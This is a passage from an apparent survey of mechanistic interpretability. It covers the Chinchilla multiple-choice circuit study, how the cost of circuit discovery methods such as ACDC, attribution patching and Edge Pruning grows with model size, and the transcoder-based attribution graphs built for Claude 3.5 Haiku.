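This result is not comparable with the 87 per cent for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues disabled every head outside their circuit, so the circuit had to do the whole task. In Chinchilla, the 45 components received outputs from a run in which the rest of the model had already computed the answer. As Lieberum and colleagues pointed out, patching in this direction finds a cross-section of a circuit, a set of components that all the relevant information passes through at one stage.

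### Four kinds of head

Lieberum and colleagues sorted the output heads by where they attend from the last token. Correct-letter heads attend to the label of the right answer, and one of them had the largest direct effect of any head. Single-letter heads mostly attend to the same letter whichever answer is right. Uniform heads attend to all four labels about equally. Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen information already there. The boundaries between these groups are not sharp, and the role of the amplification heads is a guess based on their attention and their late position in the model.

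The attention patterns were also evidence about earlier steps. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activation at the label "(B)" can contain information about the options before it, but not about the text of option B. A correct-letter head therefore can't determine from that label alone that B is right, and must usually get the answer from somewhere else.

Path patching to the queries of the correct-letter heads pointed to a head in layer 24. This head attends from the last token to the end of the correct option's text, and its output makes the correct-letter heads attend to the matching label. It had stood out earlier because its total effect was large but its direct effect was small, as expected if it works through other heads. The researchers called it and two similar heads content gatherers. GPT-2's S-inhibition heads also act on the name movers by changing their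 queries.

### What the correct-letter heads respond to

Wang and colleagues had mostly traced where information goes. Lieberum and colleagues also wanted to understand its content well enough to predict how the heads would behave on new kinds of prompt.

They split each query $q$ and key $k$ into its average over many prompts and a remainder, $q = q_\mu + q_\delta$ and $k = k_\mu + k_\delta$. The dot product that determines attention is then

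$$(q_\mu + q_\delta) \cdot (k_\mu + k_\delta)$$

which multiplies out into four parts. Only the product of the two remainders, $q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$, differed usefully between right and wrong labels. The researchers applied singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the remainders from 1,024 prompts. They kept the top three directions, which captured about 65 to 80 per cent of the variation. Attention computed from these three numbers worked as well on the multiple-choice task as attention computed from the full vectors.

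The four labels help explain this compression, since four points always fit in a three-dimensional space. In one head, the keys formed four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron, as four equally distinct labels would. The experiment shows that the heads don't need the remaining directions for this task, but it doesn't show what the three directions mean.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item", in which case the heads should work with any labels. Changing the punctuation between options or dropping the introductory sentence made little difference, but when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, patching the three-dimensional attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss (a measure of how little probability the model gives the right letter). The queries and keys still pointed in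 roughly the same directions, but their remainders were shorter. If both remainders shrink by half, their dot product falls to a quarter, and the head distinguishes much less sharply between the labels.

The correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing when the labels were numbers. This is a poor test of the researchers' explanation, because Chinchilla did badly on these prompts and the researchers had to change the wording as well as the labels. It does suggest that the heads don't represent position in a list in a way that works for every kind of label.

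The Chinchilla researchers also tried to write a correct-letter head as a short computer program that finds the right item number, looks for the label with that number and copies its letter. They conceded that the names in the program were only approximately right. The program had no good way to express that a head recognises the second item strongly when its label is B, more weakly when the label is a random letter and hardly at all when it is 2.

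Other models also have trouble with random letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled options Q, Z, R and X, and found that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model initially gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. It switched to Q, Z, R and X only in layer 29 of 32, whereas with ordinary labels patching could already change its answer at layer 24. If Chinchilla makes a similar late correction, the correct-letter heads alone would explain only part of its behaviour on such prompts.

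### Which steps worked at 70 billion parameters

The search for the final components scaled well. Logit attribution covered all of Chinchilla at once, and the joint patch confirmed that the selected components carry the answer. There were more of them than in GPT-2 small, where just three heads accounted for most of the increase in the right name's score. This may be typical of larger models. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measured how a model's earlier yes-or-no answer affects its next answer. The ten most important heads accounted for the entire effect in the smallest models, 41 to 79 per cent of it in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28 to 40 per cent at 70 to 72 billion. Some decline is expected because ten heads are a much smaller share of a large model, but a person still has more heads to examine.

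Earlier steps were harder to trace. When a correct-letter head attends to a label, it needs information there about which letter to output. Lieberum and colleagues found that this information comes from many MLP layers, mostly after layer 15, and that different correct-letter heads depend on different layers. They did not find a small group of layers that they could study as they had the heads. They also did not explain how the model condenses an option into its last token, or how the content gatherers pick the right option.

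They suggested that a content gatherer's query might summarise the question, so that the head only has to match it with the most similar option. Another possibility is that the model marks the right option as correct while reading it. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that such marks can't be the only mechanism, because they would fail on some prompts, such as those that list the options before the question, where the model can't yet identify the right option as it reads them.

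Researchers have since made progress on this part of the circuit in smaller models by using linear probes. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen to identify the winning option. They then shuffled the letters but kept the options in order. Right after the last option, the probes could still identify the winner's position in the list but not its new letter, and close to the answer the reverse was true. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and attach a letter to it later. Wong and colleagues warned that studies focused on the last token, as the Chinchilla study mostly was, may miss the earlier choice. Lieberum and colleagues had already inferred that the choice probably comes before the correct-letter heads act, but they had not located it.

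Neither hand analysis explained the MLP layers. Lieberum and colleagues treated each of the 13 as a single unit and found that most favour one or two letters. They acknowledged that this hides which neurons are responsible, and that groups of neurons would probably be a better unit because of superposition. Researchers later used transcoder features as such units. Attention was also only partly explained, because finding where a head attends does not explain why it attends there. Two years after the Chinchilla study, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues proposed a way to explain attention patterns through such features in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

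The researchers chose from the start not to study how Chinchilla retrieves facts, so the lack of an explanation can't count as a failure of the method on a model this size.

### What stood in the way

Software was an obstacle that the team overcame. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Rahtz and Mikulik designed the first version of the code for small models, and Kramár then redesigned it extensively for large ones. The team also thanked two colleagues for help with DeepMind's language models and for accommodating the changes that interpretability work required. An outside group with the weights of a comparable model would have had to do much of this engineering itself, whereas for a linear probe it would only have had to save activations.

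Human labour was a bigger obstacle. Lieberum and colleagues called identifying and classifying components by hand "very labor intensive". Each step required a new judgement, such as which heads belonged together or which change to a prompt would test a guess. They wanted future work to automate as much of this as possible, and others were already attempting to do so with automated circuit search. Labour also limited the work on GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Wang and colleagues did not have time for several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads.

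More labour might not have been enough. Lieberum and colleagues described their results as "relatively noisy and at times contradictory" and asked for better tools. Their experiments ran as intended, but they could not interpret the negative effects on prompts with answer B or the weak total effects of the top two components. They suspected that backup behaviour of the kind found in GPT-2 small was distorting some measurements.

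Several of these problems had already appeared in GPT-2 small, which had backup heads as well as MLP layers and attention patterns that nobody could explain. The noise and the diffuse MLP contributions in Chinchilla may be due to its size, but the two studies also used different tasks, and finding the letter of an answer may be a messier computation than finding a name. Wang and colleagues briefly tested the same sentences on GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large as GPT-2 small. The behaviour already looked more complicated in that model, even though it is far smaller than Chinchilla. A small set of heads again affected the output directly, but some of them did not attend to either name.

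## How computing cost grows with model size

Computing cost could explain why so few groups traced circuits in models with 70 billion parameters, if circuit analysis needs many more runs of a model than probing does and the number of runs rises with model size.

### From GPT-2 small to 70 billion parameters

Running a transformer on one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a forward pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 600 times as much computation as one through GPT-2 small.

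Probing takes one forward pass per example and then a regression at each layer, on 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 8,192 in Llama 2 70B. The computation for an exact regression grows more than 600-fold between the two models, but it remains a small part of the total. For example, Gurnee and Tegmark used 39,585 place names for their world map. If each name is ten tokens long, the forward passes through Llama 2 70B take about $5.5 \times 10^{16}$ operations, and fitting a probe at each of the 80 layers adds less than 1 per cent. The total computation for probing therefore also grows about 600-fold.

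The cost of finding a circuit depends on how many parts and connections there are to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, 156 components in all. In the usual count, each head has three separate inputs, for its queries, keys and values. Each of these can receive information from the token embedding and from every component in earlier layers. An MLP layer can also receive it from the heads in its own layer, and the final output can receive it from everything. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the number of edges is

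$$E = 3H\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\bigl(1+(H+1)\ell\bigr) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(H+1)\ell + 1 + (H+1)L$$

The first sum counts edges into heads, the second counts edges into MLP layers, and the remaining edges lead to the output. The total is roughly 1.5 times the square of the number of heads, and nearly all of these edges lead into heads.

| | GPT-2 small | 80 layers of 64 heads | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
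| Parameters | 117 million | 70 billion | 600 |
| Heads and MLP layers | 156 | 5,200 | 33 |
| Edges | 32,491 | 39.7 million | 1,220 |
| Cost of probing | | | 600 |
| Cost of patching each head and MLP layer | | | 20,000 |
| Cost of testing each edge | | | 730,000 |

The last three rows assume the same number of prompts of the same length for both models, and one full forward pass per test. They also assume that every head has its own keys and values, as in Chinchilla. In Llama 2 70B, groups of eight heads share keys and values, which reduces the count to about 17 million edges and the growth in cost to about 300,000-fold.

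The number of edges depends more on how many layers and heads a model has than on its parameter count. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists 80,581 edges for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 10,009 for one with a billion, because the smaller model has more layers and more heads per layer. The paper's totals are lower than the formula's because it counts a head's queries, keys and values as one input.

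Patching smaller units takes even more compute. Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt, because it has 80 layers of 32,768 neurons and each neuron is counted separately at every token (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Exact patching would take one forward pass for each node and each pair of prompts.

Patching larger units takes much less computation. Patching every head and MLP layer of Chinchilla once, on one pair of prompts, takes 5,200 runs, compared with 39,585 for the world map. Repeating this for 128 prompts, the number Lieberum and colleagues used to rank components, would take about 670,000 runs, which is expensive, but a company that trains such models could afford it.

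### Testing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the search for a circuit into three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide which units to use, and patch repeatedly to remove whatever isn't needed for the behaviour. The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step.

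ACDC starts with the full graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces the information each carries with its value from a corrupted prompt, one that does not call for the behaviour. It then measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If $H$ is the graph so far and $H'$ is the same graph without the edge, ACDC removes the edge permanently when

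$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.01 and the divergence is currently 0.100. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.104, ACDC drops the edge and judges the next one against 0.104. If removing that next edge would raise the divergence to 0.130, ACDC keeps it. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total increase, which can build up over thousands of edges.

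ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's about 32,000 edges on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a later year. All 68 belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. The method was not reliable on every task, and its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and measure, and in one case on the order in which it tested the edges.

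ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of forward passes it needs grows in proportion to the number of edges, or roughly with the square of the number of components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) overstates this growth as exponential in the number of components.

Even so, the search would take too long on a large model. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) ran ACDC on GPT-2 small with 200 examples of the task of choosing between two names. The run took 18,783 seconds, or more than five hours, on one H100 GPU. Multiplying that time by 730,000 gives about 430 years. This is probably an overestimate, because a small model leaves much of an H100 idle, but even a tenth of that would be 43 years. Each test also depends on the result of the previous one, which limits how much researchers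 can speed up the search by using more GPUs.

### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, avoids the separate runs. A researcher runs the model on the original prompt and on the corrupted one and stores the activations. A backward pass on the original prompt then gives the gradient of the chosen measure $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to every activation. For a component whose activation is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of patching is

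$$\hat{I} = (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a}$$

If $a = (1, 2)$, $a' = (3, 1)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, -1)$, the estimate is $2 \times 0.5 + (-1) \times (-1) = 2$. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every head or neuron in the model.

Bansal and colleagues scored the heads of OPT-66B by the absolute value of the same expression with $a'$ set to zero, so this kind of ranking was already practical at that size in 2022.

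The estimate is exact only if the measure changes linearly as the activation moves from $a$ to $a'$. Kramár, Lieberum and their colleagues identified two situations in which the estimate can miss an important component.

One case where the gradient estimate fails is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the first scores 6 higher than the second, so it gets 0.998 of the attention. On the corrupted prompt, the first scores 2 lower than the second, and its share falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But at a score difference of 6, the slope of the share with respect to that difference is only about 0.0025, so multiplying by the change of −8 gives an estimated drop of 0.02. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Recalculating the weights for all queries and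 keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other problem is that a component's direct and indirect effects, which path patching was designed to separate, can cancel. If the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2, but a gradient that overstates the indirect effect by a ninth gives an estimate of zero. This can be fixed by repeating the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect keeps it from cancelling the direct effect. For Chinchilla, this would take 80 backward passes regardless of the number of components, or about half that if intermediate results are reused.

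The method with both repairs is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using prompts about cities and countries, the task with two names, and unrelated passages of text. They ranked the nodes by estimated effect, patched the top ones exactly, and counted the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. Ordinary attribution patching needed fewer passes than the other methods they tried, such as patching random groups of nodes, and AtP\* found some important nodes that ordinary attribution patching had missed.

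Exact patching of the top-ranked nodes exposes false positives, but a node with a wrongly low score may never be patched. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patched random groups of the remaining nodes to estimate how large a missed effect could be. They tested whether nodes were ranked correctly but did not test the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes, and they did not rule out different behaviour in the largest models.

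### From scored edges to a circuit

Syed and colleagues applied the same formula to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching, scores every edge and keeps the $k$ with the largest absolute scores. On two of three tasks, its circuits were closer than ACDC's to those people had found by hand.

The scores were nevertheless poor estimates of what exact patching would give. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, exact effects accounted for only 27 per cent of the variation in the estimates. The method also fails when the measure is KL divergence from the full model, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero before anything is removed, so every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues also acknowledged that circuits found by humans are an imperfect standard. Matching such a circuit closely doesn't guarantee that the selected edges can perform the task on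 their own.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested exactly that. They also proposed Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. It gives each edge a number $z$ between 0 and 1 and passes on the mixture

$$z\,y + (1 - z)\,\tilde{y}$$

where $y$ is the sending component's output on the original prompt and $\tilde{y}$ its output on the corrupted one. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only these numbers, so that the output stays close to the full model's while most of the $z$ values fall towards zero. At the end, the method rounds each $z$ to 0 or 1. Unlike edge attribution patching, it can take account of edges that matter only in combination.

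These results are for the two-name task in GPT-2 small. Each method kept about 3.4 per cent of the edges, and the divergence was measured on 200 examples.

| Method | Divergence from the full model | Time for 200 examples | Time for 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | Not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 s | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 3,042 s |

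Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of about 0.69, so the circuits from both older methods did worse than chance. Edge Pruning's running time hardly rises because the researchers fixed the number of training steps.

Other groups looked for a better compromise between speed and accuracy. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, used edge attribution patching to discard unpromising edges and then ran Edge Pruning on the rest, which cut the time from 2,921 to 1,579 seconds in GPT-2 small. The first stage had to keep many edges, because otherwise it dropped some of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name mover heads but have low individual scores. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, split each activation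 into the part due to a chosen component and the remainder, and followed both through the model. This method used no gradients and reduced the search from hours to seconds.

### A circuit in a 13-billion-parameter model

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, using 32 H100 GPUs. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit using a prompt with only instructions and another using a prompt with three worked examples. Without edges from the token embedding, the formula above gives exactly the 3,872,820 edges they report for this model.

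| | Edges | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Circuit found with instructions | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit uses less than 0.04 per cent of the edges and comes within three points of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. The two circuits gave the same answers as the model on 90.00 and 91.25 per cent of questions. The large overlap between the circuits suggests that the model evaluates the expressions in much the same way with both prompts, although using only the shared edges lowers accuracy by 21 points when the prompt includes examples.

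This GPU search removed more than 99.9 per cent of the graph, but each circuit still had over a thousand edges. The search identified connections that could do most of the task, but not what information passed along them. Bhaskar and colleagues examined one small region by hand and formed a conjecture about it, but left a full explanation to future work.

### Correcting the estimates

In 2026, researchers found ways to make attribution patching more accurate without returning to a full set of exact measurements. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch, and much less to the curvature of the patched component itself. They added the next term of the Taylor expansion:

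$$\hat{I}_2 = \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $\delta = a' - a$, $g$ is the gradient, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. An extra backward pass gives $H\delta$ without computing all of $H$. For large changes, they divided the path from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and applied the formula at each.

In the saturated attention example, the true drop is 0.88. A single corrected step estimates it at 0.10, and five steps estimate it at 0.92. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the five-step version reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82 per cent. Integrated gradients, an established alternative that averages the gradient along the path, would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on models that size or larger.

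In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) used the fact that many of the method's errors on the same prompt have the same sign. They measured a small sample of neurons exactly, added the sample's median error to the estimates for the others, and used their remaining measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. They measured about 1 per cent of the neurons in three layers of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The remaining error was about 1 per cent of the total effect, which was 14 to 18 per cent lower than when they used the same time only to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. Corrections learned from earlier prompts were less reliable. They cut the error in average effects by at least 75 per cent on factual questions, but raised it by 52 per cent on the two-name task in one model.

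These results concern the effects of single components. An accurate ranking doesn't guarantee a working circuit, because ranking edges separately can select pieces that don't connect. Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with a version of edge attribution patching improved by integrated gradients. In Pythia models above 160 million parameters, the gradient method's circuits kept 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79 to 99 per cent.

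Their main experiment showed how much a circuit can vary with the inputs. The task was to copy the next token from a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. They ran ACDC on common and rare tokens in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, repeated each search three times with fresh samples, and obtained 75 circuits. The whole procedure took about 736 GPU-hours.

The circuits for common and rare tokens contained different edges, but they worked on each other's inputs. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most token groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with tokens of similar frequency gave different edges. One search therefore does not identify a unique mechanism. Researchers need several searches to find the part that stays the same, which multiplies the computation required.

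### How much computing cost explains

With attribution patching, the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of components. Scoring edges takes extra arithmetic, because each edge requires its own product of two vectors. For 39.7 million edges and vectors of 8,192 numbers, this takes about as much computation as four or five more forward passes. Edge attribution patching took 21 seconds in GPT-2 small, which scales up to less than half a day for 70 billion parameters, compared with 430 years for ACDC. Computing time therefore can't explain why researchers didn't rank the components of more large models.

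Memory is a more serious limit, but only for some methods. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 gigabytes, more than one H100 can hold, and this applies equally to probing. Edge Pruning must also keep every component's output separate instead of adding it to the residual stream. In a model shaped like Chinchilla, that means 5,201 vectors of 8,192 numbers per token, about five times as much data as in CodeLlama-13B. If the number of GPUs grew in proportion, the search would need about 160 GPUs. Few university groups have that many, but companies train models of this size on far larger clusters.

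Approximation error matters more for edges than for components. Researchers can check the highest-scoring heads or neurons by exact patching, and the 2026 corrections work on a model with 32 billion parameters. The fast scores are much less reliable for whole circuits, and the methods that find better circuits are slow or need a lot of memory. The computation required is therefore still a good explanation for the shortage of reliable edge-level circuits in models with 70 billion parameters. Transcoder features may be better units than heads or neurons, but training the transcoders takes additional computation.

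Limited computing power is a weaker explanation for the shortage of full accounts. Bhaskar and colleagues had enough computing power to find two circuits in a 13-billion-parameter model, but still could not say how the model evaluates a Boolean expression. The Chinchilla team had confirmed 45 important components, but was held up because people had to work out what those components did. In both cases, more GPUs could have produced more scores or a smaller graph, but people would still have had to interpret them.

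## Replacement models and attribution graphs

Edge Pruning can reduce a 13-billion-parameter model to about a thousand edges, but those edges still connect attention heads and whole MLP layers, each of which has many unrelated functions. From 2023, researchers tried to make circuits more readable by replacing these nodes with features, each ideally representing one concept. They trained additional networks to break activations down into features, then traced how the features affect one another. By March 2025, this work had produced partial circuits for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

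### From neurons to features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that copies a model's activations by way of a much wider layer, in which almost every unit is zero. For an activation $h$ it computes

$$z = f(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where $f$ never returns a negative number. The entries of $z$ are the features. According to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, there are often at least 32 times as many of them as there are numbers in $h$. Training keeps $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ and limits how many features are active at once.

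In the earlier example of superposition, two neurons represented France as $(1, 0)$, Poland as $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and China as $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Suppose an autoencoder has three features and uses these three vectors as its weights, for both encoding and decoding. The activation for Poland has a dot product of 1 with the Polish vector and −0.5 with the other two. $f$ sets the negative values to zero, so only the Polish feature is active. The autoencoder has replaced two neurons that respond to several countries with three features that respond to one country each. The reconstruction can still be poor. If France and Poland are both present, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$, their two features have values of about 0.5 instead of 1, and the reconstruction is only half as long as the original.

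In 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Researchers soon applied the method to commercial models, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 as examples. The Claude 3 Sonnet study appeared in May 2024, about seven months after the one-layer study. A list of active features is like the output of many probes, except that nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand. The list does not explain how the model got from one feature to the next.

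The obstacle is the MLP between one layer's features and the next layer's, because each of its thousands of neurons applies a non-linear function. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two features. If both are 1, the neuron outputs 1, and removing either feature reduces the output to 0. Each feature then seems responsible for the whole output, and no fixed weight describes its contribution.

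A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features therefore take the place of the neurons. Each feature adds up contributions from earlier features and applies a threshold to the total, so the non-linearity is now inside a unit that a person can label. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to trace effects between features in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), and Anthropic's method builds on theirs.

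### The cross-layer transcoder

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the features there have activations

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell)$$

JumpReLU returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what all features so far write to it:

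$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\right)$$

The first sum penalises errors in predicting the true outputs $y^\ell$. The second penalises active features, with $\lambda$ setting its weight and $c$ its scale. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty on a strongly active feature barely increases if the feature becomes stronger. When the expression in brackets rises from 1 to 3, its tanh rises only from 0.76 to 0.995. The loss therefore discourages having many active features more than it discourages having strong ones.

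Cross-layer transcoders shorten circuits because their features can write to several layers. Models often amplify the same information layer after layer, and with a separate transcoder for each layer, every repetition appears as another step. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, as Croatia goes with Zagreb, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but can hide part of the model's computation. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, an interaction missing from the cross-layer graph.

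Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of several sizes on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the figures for the largest in each case:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

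A replacement model is the original model with every MLP layer's output replaced by the transcoder's. For the 18-layer model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The researchers used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text. Still, the replacement is a poor substitute for the original if they disagree on half of these prompts.

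### How to build an attribution graph

For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns and the numbers it divides the residual stream by to normalise it. The local replacement model uses these stored values and adds back the difference between each true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. It therefore gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute that output in a different way.

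With those values frozen, everything between two features is linear. The effect of an earlier feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}\left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_\ell\,W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and the sum runs over the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads the stream. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a change in the stream after layer $\ell$ reaches the position and layer of $t$, either by staying in the stream or by passing through attention heads.

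Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 on a "Texas" feature, while a "state" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4. Their edges to the Texas feature are 1.5 and 0.8. If the correction terms contribute −0.3, the Texas feature's total input is 2.0. It outputs this value if its threshold is below 2.0 and is otherwise inactive.

In the resulting attribution graph, the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the correction terms (called error nodes) and the candidate output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

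$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, suppose an output receives 0.6 of its input from X and 0.4 from Y, and X receives half of its own input from Y. Then Y's influence on the output is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, more than X's 0.6, although X has the stronger direct edge. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the total influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500, and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by 20 per cent.

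Pruning had these effects on the attribution graph for a prompt about the acronym of an invented security group. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from non-error nodes still in the graph.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

To label the remaining features, a person reads passages in which each one is active and checks which output tokens it promotes. The person then groups similar features. The published diagrams show these groups, so they are much simpler than the pruned graphs.

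### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes one of the paper's prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer from a similar sentence, or it could identify the state and then its capital.

The graph had evidence of both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. In one path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which promoted features that make the model output "Austin". In another, features for the word "capital" activated features that promote capital cities in general, and these also promoted "Austin". The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

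The researchers tested this account in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for capital cities in general hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the general capital features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then built a graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the California features in it. Suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features on the Dallas prompt changed the answer to "Sacramento".

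The changed answers are better evidence than the changes in features. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, the direct effects of one feature on another are almost bound to match the graph, because both are calculated from the same weights. But the graph's predictions about later steps and the output can be wrong. The interventions were also strong. Setting features to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers usually set them to negative multiples of their original values. In *Circuit Tracing*, they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The swap is good evidence that a representation of the state affects the answer, but it is little help in estimating how much of the normal answer comes from that path.

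Parallel steps were easier to see in an addition problem. For "36+59=", some features tracked the approximate size of the numbers, while others responded to their last digits. One of the last-digit features responded when the first number ended in 6 and the second in 9, and promoted totals ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two paths but did not predict the second answer.

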